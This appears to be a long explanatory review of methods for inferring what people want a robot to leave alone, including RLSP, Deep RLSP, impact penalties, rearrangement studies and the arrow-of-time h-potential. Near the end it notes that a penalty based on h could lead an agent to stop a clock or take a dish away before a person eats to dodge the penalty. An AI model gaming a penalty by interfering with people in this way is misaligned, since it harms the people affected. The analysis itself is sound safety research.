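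Suppose Alice had one step, in which she could either break the vase or leave it alone, and the only feature, with weight $\theta$, is whether the vase is broken. The model gives her a probability of $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ of breaking it. At $\theta = 0$ this is 1/2, and the observed state contains no broken vase, so the gradient is $0 - 1/2 = -1/2$ and the weight falls. Without a prior, the weight would keep falling forever, because every lower value makes the intact vase slightly more probable. RLSP therefore includes a prior, a bell curve centred on zero that makes large weights less plausible. The weight settles at about −0.40 if the curve's standard deviation is 1, and at about −1.56 if it is 3. The weight is negative because the vase is intact, but its size depends heavily on the standard deviation the designer picked.

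**Add the specified reward.** The weights that RLSP infers usually favour the observed state over any other, so a robot that followed them alone would often just stand still. To make it do its job, Shah and colleagues used the sum

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ holds the weights in the designer's stated reward. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task and not the penalty, so a larger value makes the robot less cautious.

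Adding the two rewards is a stopgap, since they are bound to conflict. People give a robot instructions because they want something to change, while the inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room, which provides no evidence that Alice likes tidiness, even if she has just asked the robot to tidy up. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the specified weights instead of on zero, then using the inferred weights as the final reward. This worked about as well as the sum, though there were some signs that the sum was slightly more robust.

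One suggestion was to split the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the things she wanted to keep as they were, and to give the robot only the second part. People living in one house have different errands but mostly agree that nobody should break the vases, so comparing them might separate the two parts, though RLSP assumes that one person with one set of weights produced the whole state. The other suggestion was to have the robot notice conflicts and ask Alice about them, but her answers would be human labels.

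### Six tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the specified reward leaves out something Alice wants. They compared it with three other policies. The first follows only the specified reward. The second adds a penalty for any difference between the current features and those of the observed state. The third uses relative reachability, the penalty on making states unreachable, with inaction as the baseline. In these tests, RLSP knew the state in which Alice started.

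| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
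| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with a vase, the robot has to reach a purple door, and the shortest route goes through the vase. Alice had walked through the same room to a different door without breaking the vase. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot went around it. Both penalties also kept the robot from breaking the vase, because breaking it changes a feature and makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. RLSP also inferred a small positive weight on standing on carpets, but only because Alice's likely routes happened to cross them.

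The toy train runs round a track in the same room and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position is one of the features, so the penalty on changed features led the robot to break the train immediately to keep it in one place. This interference destroyed something valuable. Relative reachability avoided the mistake because a broken train can't be repaired. RLSP avoided it by putting no weight on the train's position, since no preference about where the train should be would help explain the observed state. It put a negative weight on broken trains for the same reason as on broken vases.

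The apple test has no specified task. There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot is switched on. Apples don't get into baskets by themselves, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted them there, and the robot continued picking them. RLSP also inferred a negative weight on apples still on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. Alice had neither preference, but these errors did no harm. The two penalties could not make the robot harvest apples, because they can only discourage actions.

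It is less clear that a method for avoiding side effects should infer tasks from the state it finds. Shah and colleagues point out that a robot might carry out the task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. For example, it might see a basket of apples and start picking fruit when she had asked it to sweep the yard.

The batteries test is the best evidence that inferred weights can do something useful that a uniform penalty can't. The toy train now needs a fresh battery every ten steps or it stops, and nobody restocks the batteries it uses. There were two spare batteries at the start, but only one is left when the robot is switched on. Alice wants the robot to stand at the purple door and the train to keep running. The specified reward includes both wishes in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

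Using the last battery is an irreversible change, so both penalties count it as a side effect. Under either penalty, the robot in the easy version uses the battery only if the designer sets the penalty low enough, and in the hard version it has no reason to use it. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe an everyday form of this problem, in which a robot asked for coffee goes out and buys some because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice was willing to use up batteries. Its robot picked up the remaining battery, waited at the door, and left only to deliver it to the train.

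But RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because she would have acted in nearly the same way whether she wanted to keep the train running or get rid of batteries. The mistake is harmless in this test, where using up the battery is the right thing to do, but the same weight would give a robot in a house with spare batteries a reason to throw them out.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method that avoids this kind of confusion. A person moves an object in a scene while the robot's planned motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. Such an edit is a label, because the person makes it to teach the robot. Alice was not trying to teach anyone when she put the battery in the train, so she had no reason to change one thing at a time.

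In the last test, the vase stands on the robot's route to the purple door but far from any route Alice would have taken. RLSP inferred a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase. This case matches the top row of the table in the previous example, where nobody crosses the hallway and the odds stay even. The two penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked. RLSP has no evidence to use when a robot does something that nobody in the house has done before, and people often buy robots to do such things.

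These worlds are small, and the researchers designed each one to bring out a particular strength or weakness. They also used the true reward to choose $\lambda$ for every method. The table therefore shows what each method can do under favourable conditions, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed in a real house.

### When the agent doesn't know how the past began

A robot in a real house would not know where Alice was or what state the house was in when she began. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the robot treating every starting state as equally likely.

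Most of the results changed only slightly. In the two rooms with a vase near Alice's route, RLSP put a smaller penalty on breaking the vase, because the pasts it considered now included many in which she was never close enough to break it. The mistaken weight on carpets almost disappeared, since Alice didn't cross a carpet in many of the new pasts. In the toy train test, the penalty on a broken train became slightly stronger, perhaps because Alice might have started closer to the train and so had more chances to step on it.

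The weight on apples in the basket fell, because one or both of the apples might have been there already, in which case Alice had picked fewer. The robot still harvested well. In the batteries test, RLSP inferred a tiny preference for the train losing charge, because in some of the possible pasts Alice had let it run down when she could have given it a new battery, but the robot still delivered the remaining battery.

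The outcome changed only in the far-away vase case, where the robot did better without knowing the past. As far as the robot knows, Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to her destination would have gone through the vase. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she may have avoided it, so the robot goes around it.

In the hallway example, suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to have crossed the hallway five times or never to have gone there. An intact vase then has probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.031 = 0.52$ if she is indifferent and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.774 = 0.89$ if she is careful. The probability that she is careful rises from 50% to 63%, compared with 96% if the robot knew about the crossings. This is a reasonable conclusion for a robot that doesn't know where she walked. But if she never went near the vase, its condition has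 nothing to do with her preferences, and the robot would have drawn the same conclusion about a cracked flowerpot that she was planning to throw away. The repair makes the robot more careful with things that might have been in somebody's way, but it doesn't help the robot identify which of them anyone values.

Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need not be especially careful in choosing the probabilities of different starting states. That is probably too optimistic outside a grid world. A single room has few places to start from, and from many of them the vase is in Alice's way. In a large house, a designer who spreads the probability over every possible arrangement of every room would include many histories in which nobody went near a given object, and these weaken the evidence that people care about it.

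### When the agent is wrong about how long the past lasted

RLSP also needs a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed value and measured how much true reward the robot then earned. They again left the starting state unknown, because with a known start and the wrong $T$, Alice often could not have reached the observed state in $T$ steps.

The results got worse when the robot assumed Alice had been acting for too short a time. If she has taken only one or two actions, almost any goal could explain them, so the robot remains unsure what she wants.

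When RLSP assumed too long a past, it still learned correctly what the robot should not do, but it inferred tasks less well. Every extra step is another chance for Alice to have broken the vase, so the intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares about it. In the hallway example, a robot that assumed ten crossings when there were only five would be 99.8% sure that the owner is careful, instead of 96%. But if Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, when she could have picked many more, she can't want apples very much.

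The strangest result came from the batteries environment, where RLSP performed worse when it assumed that Alice had been there for 100 steps. The train's remaining charge shows that somebody put in a battery two steps before the robot was switched on. Alice would therefore have had to wait until the 98th step to do it, and hardly any set of weights would explain that.

For a method meant to prevent side effects, overestimating the length of the past is better than underestimating it. A wrong value also did little harm in these tests, because the robot's performance fell at worst to about what it would have achieved with the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold in real life, where people make long, multi-stage plans and a robot may see the result of only part of a plan.

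RLSP also evaluates Alice's actions only by the reward she receives up to the moment the robot is switched on, so it treats the observed state as her goal. A robot switched on while Alice is halfway through cooking dinner would tend to infer that she likes chopped raw onions. Simulating a longer past would not correct this, because the missing information is what she was going to do next.

### What one snapshot of a real arrangement reveals

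The grid-world tests don't show how much an agent can learn about what a real person wants from a single arrangement. More recent research on tidying robots gives some idea, although it is about where an object should go, not how bad it would be to disturb it, and none of the systems simulates the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects in drawings of places such as a pantry, a fridge and a bathroom cabinet, which produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. They then removed some or all of the objects and tested whether computer models could put them back where the person had put them.

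The best model placed 59% of the objects correctly. It used a large language model and was given other arrangements by the same person as well as the partly filled shelves. The only model that relied on the current scene alone placed 37% correctly in kinds of place it had been trained on and 31% in other kinds. Part of this gap comes from the language model's general knowledge rather than the extra arrangements, so the figures don't exactly measure the value of a single snapshot. When the shelves were already well filled, the scene-only model did about as well as a language model that was given one earlier arrangement but not the current shelves.

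Some of the errors probably wouldn't have bothered anyone. Where all the shelves were alike, people cared more about which objects stood together than about the exact shelf, and the 108 raters who later judged the models' arrangements accepted most of the variation. A snapshot shows both the grouping and the exact shelf, but it doesn't indicate that the shelf is unimportant. A robot that treated both as deliberate would repeat RLSP's mistake with the carpets.

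Real shelves also contain misplaced objects. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, note that earlier tidying methods typically assume the objects already in view are where they belong. They built test scenes with some objects deliberately misplaced and found that existing models struggle with them. A language model generated the scenes and their fictional residents, so the tests show how robust the models are but not how untidy real homes are.

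RLSP makes a milder assumption than these tidying methods because it models people as Boltzmann-rational, which means they sometimes make mistakes. It can treat a mug in the fridge as a mistake if that is more probable than a preference for cold mugs. But it allows only for random mistakes, so a shelf that somebody has meant to fix for three years would mislead it, as would rubbish that each person in a household is waiting for somebody else to take out.

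## Does the inference survive without hand-written features and known dynamics?

In the grid worlds, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP a short list of features, including broken vases, and an exact model of what each action does. A household robot would have neither, and mistakes in its features or its model can badly mislead it. Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but whose model omits the fact that dust settles by itself. It would conclude that Alice wants her vases dusty. RLSP also has to consider every possible past, and even a moderately large environment has far too many of them.

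*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, an attempt to remove these requirements. Deep RLSP samples a few likely pasts instead of considering all of them, and learns most of what RLSP was given. A blog post with the same title (Lindner and Shah, 2021) explains where each part comes from.

| What the method needs | Source in RLSP | Source in Deep RLSP |
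|---|---|---|
| Features of a state | Written by hand | A network trained on records of random behaviour |
| The result of each action | Known exactly | A simulator |
| What Alice would do under the current weights | Computed exactly | A policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| The action Alice probably just took | Sum over all pasts | An inverse policy, trained on records of that policy |
| The state in which she took it | Sum over all pasts | An inverse dynamics model, trained on records of random behaviour |

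### Backwards, then forwards

An ordinary policy gives the next action from the current state. An inverse policy $\pi^{-1}$ works the other way and predicts which action led to the current state. Inverse dynamics, $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$, then predict the state in which Alice took that action. Deep RLSP starts from the observed state $s_0$ and alternates between the two:

$$a_t \sim \pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1}), \qquad s_t \sim \mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

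After $T$ rounds it has one plausible past, beginning in some state $s_{-T}$. It then returns to the present by simulating forwards from $s_{-T}$ with the policy that is best under the current weights. The gradient is the difference between the features in the two simulations:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t)\right],$$

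where $\phi(s)$ is the list of learned features. Suppose the reconstructed pasts contain no broken vases, while the current policy, starting from the same places, leaves a vase broken for an average of 1.2 steps. The gradient for that feature is −1.2, so its weight falls. The agent then retrains its policy on the new weights and breaks fewer vases, and the gradient shrinks. When the simulations agree, the weights stop changing.

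This formula follows from RLSP's gradient if actions have certain results. RLSP compares each of Alice's actions with her typical action, using the total $F_t$ of each feature that she could expect from then on. If nothing happens by chance, the expected result of an action is also its actual result, and most of the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(\phi(s_t) + F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - F_t(s_t)\Big) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t) - F_{-T}(s_{-T}).$$

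The forward simulation estimates the last term. The simulated robots in the main experiments behave deterministically, but chance affects what happens in a house. Suppose a draught has an even chance of knocking over a vase and Alice can't prevent it. If the vase survives, the backward simulation contains no breakage and the forward simulation contains half a breakage on average, so the difference is −1/2 and Alice appears to care about the vase. RLSP's full gradient is zero here, because it evaluates her actions by their expected results. A version of Deep RLSP for real houses would have to keep the terms that cancel when the dynamics are deterministic.

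Errors also build up in the backward simulation because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. Deep RLSP therefore begins with pasts one step long and adds a step whenever the gradient becomes small. By the time it simulates a long past, its weights already fit the most recent part.

### Where the features come from

The features come from a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses a state $s$ into a short list of numbers $z$ and a decoder that tries to rebuild the state from them. Training minimises

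$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s)}\big[\ln p(s \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(s \mid z)$ is the decoder's distribution over states. The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the state badly. The second measures how far the codes differ from a fixed bell curve $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from giving every state its own unrelated code. Deep RLSP uses the code as $\phi(s)$, and the reward is still a weighted sum, $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$. Nobody has to list the features, but the encoder isn't trained to capture what people value.

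If a neural network can assign any reward to any state, the reward that best explains one observed state is high for that state and zero for all others. If Alice had wanted only to reach $s_0$, she would very probably have ended up there, so no other reward makes the observation much more likely. A robot with this reward would learn nothing about vases. If the lamp were on instead of off, the room would no longer be in state $s_0$, and the robot would get zero reward whether the vase was intact or broken.

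A weighted sum of features prevents this because states that share a feature also share its contribution to the reward. What the agent learns about the vase in the dark room therefore applies in the lit one too. The choice of features determines what the agent can generalise, so learning the features only moves the designer's assumptions into the network and its training data.

### What one state taught a simulated robot

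The researchers tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used in robot learning. They trained a policy on a known reward and gave Deep RLSP only a single state from that policy's behaviour. They then measured how much of the original reward the policy Deep RLSP produced could earn. For comparison, they rewarded an agent for having features similar to the observed state's, without simulating the past.

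In the pendulum task, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a perfect score is 1,000. Deep RLSP scored 303, and the similarity reward scored 6. When the observed state came from a cheetah-like robot running backwards, the similarity reward did better, scoring about 12,400 to Deep RLSP's 5,730.

The likely explanation is that the cheetah's state already contains most of the information about the task. As Lindner and Shah note, a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as joint positions, so a snapshot of a running robot shows that it is moving fast and in which direction. An agent that tries to match those features will run. Simulating the past can then add little information, and it introduces errors from the inverse models.

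A snapshot of a balanced pole is less informative. The pole is almost upright and almost still, and the snapshot doesn't show the continual small corrections that keep it there. A similarity reward that uses the observed features as weights may even encourage the wrong behavior. If the snapshot happens to show a tilt of 0.02 to the left, the agent earns more by letting the pole lean further left. The backward simulation can show that the pole has stayed up for several steps, while in the forward simulation an untrained policy drops it.

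Reconstructing the past therefore seems to help when the observed state depended on choices that aren't visible in it, as with an intact vase in a busy hallway. But the pendulum and the cheetah are only two tasks, and both required the agent to learn what to do rather than what to leave alone. RLSP's success in the toy train test, where the penalty on changed features failed, is more direct evidence about side effects.

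Some behaviour is hard to describe with a reward function. The researchers used DADS, an algorithm that finds distinct ways of moving without a reward, to produce a cheetah that balances on its front leg and another that jumps. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of each skill from one or a handful of states. Nobody has a true reward for balancing, so the researchers judged the results by watching videos. The balancing cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground, and Lindner and Shah wrote that it didn't seem particularly good at balancing but had clearly learned the broad outline. By comparison, they report that a method that learns from human choices between video clips needed 750 choices to teach the cheetah to run forwards.

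### What the designers still had to supply

Deep RLSP learned to simulate backwards in time, but used an existing simulator of each environment to simulate forwards. The researchers also used these simulators to collect the random behaviour on which they trained the learned models. A household robot can't collect such data by acting at random, because it would break vases before it had learned to avoid them.

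Random behaviour wasn't always enough, even in simulation. A pole on a randomly moving cart soon falls over, which produces little data about balancing, so the pendulum test also needed data from an expert policy. The score of 303 therefore doesn't show what an agent can learn from one state and random behaviour alone. The models learned from the expert data how a balanced pole moves, but not that balancing was the goal.

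Inverse models were also hard to train, partly because many pasts can lead to the same present. A person standing in the middle of a corridor may have come from either end, but a model trained to minimise its average error would predict that they came from halfway between the two, where they are already standing. Lindner and Shah expected their simple approach to fail in much larger environments or on real robots, and hoped that better world models would solve the problem.

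In MuJoCo, the robot that learned from the observed state had the same body as the robot that produced it, so it could directly use the policy that Deep RLSP inferred. A household robot has its own task, so it needs to know only which of Alice's preferences should constrain it, not how to imitate her. Lindner and Shah left the problem of separating those preferences from the rest to later work.

The most important gap for side effects is that Deep RLSP with learned features was tested only on MuJoCo robots, and none of those tests measured damage to anything. The researchers also ran Deep RLSP on grid-world tests from the earlier work, but with hand-written features. Lindner and Shah called learning rules such as "don't break the vase" a promising use of the method, but no study from 2022 to 2026 appears to have tested that use.

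### Few successors

Only one later study clearly extends RLSP. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, wanted to explain how people guess from a single picture what somebody in it is trying to do. The cookie-crumb model had done this by simulating walks from a door and discarding every walk that missed the crumbs. Most walks missed, so the model needed more than 300,000 per goal in a room of 49 squares.

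Chandra and colleagues borrowed a solution from computer graphics. Programs that render a scene follow rays of light backwards from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach it. In the same way, their algorithm starts at the observed state $x$ and traces one path backwards into the past and another forwards to a possible goal $g$, so every path passes through $x$. It favours earlier states from which a person with that goal would probably have moved to the present one, and corrects for this preference afterwards. At each backward step, it tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to stop. The probability of the observation is then

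$$P(x \mid g) = \sum_{\text{past}}\sum_{\text{future}} \frac{P(\text{past} \mid g)\,P(\text{future} \mid g)}{|\text{past}| + |\text{future}|}\,P(\text{start}),$$

where the denominator is the length of the whole path, since the picture could show any moment on it. Ten samples per goal gave results comparable to the older method's 300,000.

The algorithm avoids two of RLSP's weaknesses because it considers pasts of every length and allows for the person being halfway through a plan. In one test, somebody is spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm forces them to leave. The algorithm infers which word they wanted to spell and which blocks they had touched. With ten samples, its error relative to its own answers with 1,000 samples was 0.36, out of a maximum of 1. Simulating only forwards gave an error of 0.99, because almost every simulated past failed to produce the observed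 blocks.

Its inferences also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people, including in a harder grid world where the person has to fetch a key before reaching a gem. As with the cookie crumbs, agreement with people doesn't show that the inferences are right.

A robot could use the inference about touched blocks to distinguish what a person arranged from what happened to be lying there. But the algorithm needs the rules of each environment and has to check every possible goal. It also assumes that the person wants to reach one goal state, so it can't represent a preference for keeping the vase intact on the way. Chandra and colleagues improved the part of RLSP that infers tasks, which is the less useful part for preventing side effects.

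Another correction comes from Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*. Their agent first practises by setting itself goals and trying to reach them, with no rewards or demonstrations. It then watches one demonstration $\tau$ and infers the goal behind it:

$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto P(g)\,\exp\left(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \ln Z_g\right).$$

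$r_g$ is the reward for reaching goal $g$, and $Z_g$ measures how much of that reward an agent would collect over all possible paths. Suppose a demonstration earns the same reward under two equally likely goals, the hallway and the attic. Because people pass through the hallway on the way to everywhere else, $Z_g$ is 6 for the hallway and 1.2 for the attic. The attic is then five times as probable as the hallway. Wantlin and colleagues prove that a similar earlier method, which leaves out $Z_g$, can systematically identify the wrong goal.

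How hard a state is to reach also matters for side effects. Dust collects easily, but a vase in a busy hallway is hard to keep intact, so a method that only copies the observed state gives the dust and the intact vase too similar a weight. Wantlin and colleagues' agent learns from its own practice how hard each state is to reach, so it doesn't need to be told the dynamics. However, it usually sees a whole demonstration, which is a label, although one test uses only the last state.

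Other work uses parts of the idea for different purposes. *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) trains a world model that runs backwards and uses it to find routes to a goal that somebody has to specify. In *Case-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Temporal Coherence* (2022), an agent imitates an expert from a tenth of the states in one demonstration, without seeing the expert's actions. A network learns whether one state can follow another within a fixed number of steps, and the agent gets more reward for reaching states similar to later ones in the demonstration. This method needs the demonstration states in order, which a single snapshot doesn't provide.

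Training on many finished arrangements can also replace the simulated past. In *ConSOR*, Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023) trained a network on 7,920 arrangements of household objects, each following one of four rules, such as grouping objects by type or by what people can do with them. The network can infer where the remaining objects belong in a half-finished arrangement without being told the rule. A single spoon kept apart from the other kitchen objects can be the decisive clue. The network needs no model of how anyone moves objects, but a program generated its training arrangements from the researchers' own rules.

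### Would it be better to watch people?

Soon after RLSP appeared, Shah compared it with inferring preferences from months of recordings of many people's behaviour. Shah guessed that the recording method would do much better because it uses far more data, and because small errors in RLSP's dynamics, features or list of possible actions lead to large errors in the inferred reward. RLSP's reward might be safer to maximise, since it mostly favours leaving things as they are, but Shah expected neither method to work well.

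The hallway example supports this judgement, since the robot could be much surer that the owner was careful when it knew how often she had crossed. Recordings supply the history that RLSP has to infer, and they don't require inverse models. They also show the owner replacing a broken vase, which a later snapshot would not show.

A snapshot can contain evidence from a much longer period than a recording. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah agreed that a robot that knew the laws of physics could learn from the state of the world almost at once, without watching billions of people for thousands of years. A vase that has survived twenty years of children and house moves is evidence of care on many occasions that a three-month recording would miss. The longer period matters more for side effects than for ordinary tasks, because people rarely have to rescue the things they most want to keep.

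Experiments with tidying robots don't settle the comparison. In Ramachandruni and Chernova's tests, the scene-only model placed at best 37% of objects correctly. A model that instead used one earlier arrangement by the same person reached 44%, but it also had a language model's general knowledge. An older method that learned from earlier arrangements without a language model reached only 28%. Ramachandruni and Chernova also found that real people's arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next than those of fictional residents who followed fixed rules. Detecting this variation requires more than one observation.

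More behavioural data doesn't remove the need for human input either. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a network that maps recorded behaviours directly to a reward function, without assuming anything about how people choose, but training it requires examples labelled with the known reward. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives a model the current task and unlabelled records of the user's past behaviour, then asks it which preference applies. The model chooses from a written list of possible preferences, so it can't choose one that nobody thought to list.

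Shah is probably right about learning what people want done, where behaviour is frequent and recordings are plentiful, but the case is weaker for learning what to leave alone. A robot can learn from recordings how people treat a vase in the hallway. If nobody goes near a vase in the attic, though, three months of video contain little more evidence about it than a single photograph.

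## Can an agent learn which changes are hard to undo from the order of events?

An agent can learn that vases break and don't mend themselves from any long record of a clumsy agent moving among vases, because the intact vase always comes before the broken one. The learning agent doesn't need to watch anyone walk around a vase. Several methods learn from the order of events in this way. They make no assumptions about what people want, and try to find out only how hard each change is to undo.

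### A function that rises with time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function $h$, which they call the h-potential, to give each state a number that tends to rise as time passes. They let an agent act at random, record the states it passes through, and choose $h$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] + \lambda\,\Omega[h],$$

where the average runs over all recorded steps. The first term alone has no maximum, because doubling every value of $h$ doubles it. $\Omega$ is therefore a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme values, and $\lambda$ here sets its strength.

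In a small world with known probabilities, the best $h$ has an exact formula. Let $p_0$ list the probability of starting in each state, and let $T$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, so that $p_0T^N$ gives the probabilities after $N$ steps. When the regulariser penalises the squares of the values of $h$, the expected rises at successive steps cancel except at the two ends, which leaves

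$$\frac{1}{N}\left[(p_0T^N - p_0)\cdot h - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2\right], \qquad\text{with its maximum at}\qquad h = \frac{p_0T^N - p_0}{\lambda}.$$

The value of a state is therefore how much more probable it is at the end than at the start, divided by $\lambda$.

Suppose a world is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2, and its next state is state 2 with probability 0.9, whichever state it is in now. After one step, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 are 0.1 and 0.9. With $N = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, $h$ is therefore $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$ for state 1 and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ for state 2. If the probability that the next state is state 2 were 0.5 instead, both values would be 0, because neither state tends to come later.

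The formula also gives 0 for every state if each state is as probable at the end as at the start. A household that breaks a glass every month and buys a new one is roughly in this position, so this version of $h$, learned from the household's records, would not distinguish broken glasses from intact ones.

It also ignores everything between the start and the end. If a world always passes through four states in the same order, the values of $h$ are proportional to −1, 0, 0 and 1. They don't rise from the second state to the third, although that step is as irreversible as the others. Rahaman and colleagues therefore also use a regulariser that penalises the square of each change in $h$. The values are then proportional to −3/2, −1/2, 1/2 and 3/2, so they rise equally at every step.

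A short calculation shows what this regulariser makes $h$ measure. Suppose two states connect only to each other, and the record contains $f$ moves from the first to the second and $b$ moves back. If $d$ is the difference between their values, training maximises

$$(f-b)\,d - \lambda(f+b)\,d^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\cdot\frac{f-b}{f+b}.$$

If the agent opens a cupboard 20 times and closes it 18 times, $d$ is about 5% of its maximum. If it breaks 20 vases and never mends one, $d$ is at its maximum, as it is if the agent kicks 20 dead leaves off a balcony. $d$ depends on how one-sided the changes are, so it doesn't measure how much people mind them.

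### What h learned in simple worlds

For larger worlds, Rahaman and colleagues trained a neural network to compute $h$. They tested it in a grid of 49 squares, about half of which held a vase that was destroyed if the agent entered the square. After training on 4,096 random runs of 128 steps each, $h$ jumped whenever the agent broke a vase and otherwise stayed level. The jumps were all roughly the same height, so $h$ in effect counted broken vases, and a penalty based on it would be about as large for the second vase as for the first.

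The researchers turned $h$ into an impact penalty by subtracting any rise from the reward:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - c\,\max\{h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\, 0\},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. An agent that trained with this penalty broke fewer vases on its way to a goal, but reached the goal less often. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since the researchers had not checked that a route without vases existed. They also made the penalty ignore any rise below 5,000 and treat all larger rises alike. That cutoff suited the jumps that broken vases had produced, but somebody had to know which jumps to look for.

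In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. It stayed level when the agent walked about or pushed a box across open floor. The network learned this difference without labels showing which pushes were mistakes. This was harder to learn than counting vases, because whether the player can undo a push depends on the layout of the walls.

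The third world contained a car in a valley between two hills. With friction, a randomly driven car tends to end up at rest at the bottom, and $h$ was highest there. For a stationary car, a graph of $h$ against position looked roughly like the hills upside down. Without friction, the car keeps swinging from side to side, so no state reliably comes later than another, and $h$ was nearly constant. The method therefore works only in worlds where some states reliably come later than others. A high $h$ also needn't mean damage, since nothing is wrong with a car at rest in a valley.

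Rahaman and colleagues then tested whether irrelevant signals would distort $h$. When they added a picture of random pixels to each state of the vase world, the changes in $h$ became noisier, but the jumps at broken vases still stood out. When they added a picture that grew steadily brighter over time, $h$ tracked the brightness and rose by a constant amount at every step, though most of the jumps remained visible.

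This weakness would matter in a house, where candles burn down, milk goes off and children grow whatever a robot does. A clock that runs at the same speed regardless of the robot's actions adds the same penalty to every step. A detour round a vase is therefore penalised more than a shorter route, though the choice between two equally long routes is unaffected. The penalty also gives the robot a reason to stop the clock if it can.

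Other people's actions cause the same problem. In the sushi test, the person's meal is an irreversible event that comes late in most runs, so $h$ would rise when the person ate. An agent could avoid the penalty by interfering and taking the dish off the belt. Relative reachability can avoid this with an inaction baseline, which requires a model of the environment. A reviewer of the conference version, *Learning the Arrow of Time for Problems in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how $h$ would perform in such test environments. In their replies, *ICLR Rebuttals*, the researchers promised to investigate and noted that $h$ needs no such model. But without such a baseline, a penalty on $h$ can't distinguish the agent's changes from everyone else's.

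An experiment with tomato plants shows that $h$ can be useful when things get worse on their own. Each of 49 plants loses 2% of its moisture per step unless the agent waters it, and a plant that dries out completely dies. After training on random runs, $h$ rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one. The size of the fall closely tracked the moisture the plant gained. A designer could use these falls to reward an agent for watering, without telling it that dry plants are bad. The same reward would be wrong where drying is the goal, since it would teach a laundry robot to keep the washing wet.

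### The pottery repairer

All the results above depend on who produced the record. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In a record of the repairer's work, broken pots come before whole ones, so $h$ rises when a pot becomes whole.

Suppose nine in ten pots are broken when they arrive at the workshop and nine in ten are whole when they leave. With $\lambda = 1$, the earlier formula gives $h = 0.8$ for a whole pot and −0.8 for a broken one. An agent using this $h$ would be penalized for mending a pot but not for smashing one, even though pots are just as fragile in the workshop as anywhere else.

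Rahaman and colleagues would ideally average over every possible policy, since very few policies repair a broken vase. This is impossible in any interesting environment, so they use a single policy that picks actions at random, reasoning that random actions won't repair a vase. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) uses the same asymmetry to teach a robot to build things, because destroying a scene is usually much easier than reaching it. The robot starts from a finished scene, which a person still has to choose, disturbs it at random, and learns from the reversed record how to get back.

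The random policy makes the sign of $h$ more trustworthy, but it explores poorly. If random runs never connect two states, $h$ may give both the same value even when the agent cannot get from one to the other, so a change that never occurred in training can look harmless. Data from random runs would also be unsafe for a household robot to collect, as would Deep RLSP's training data.

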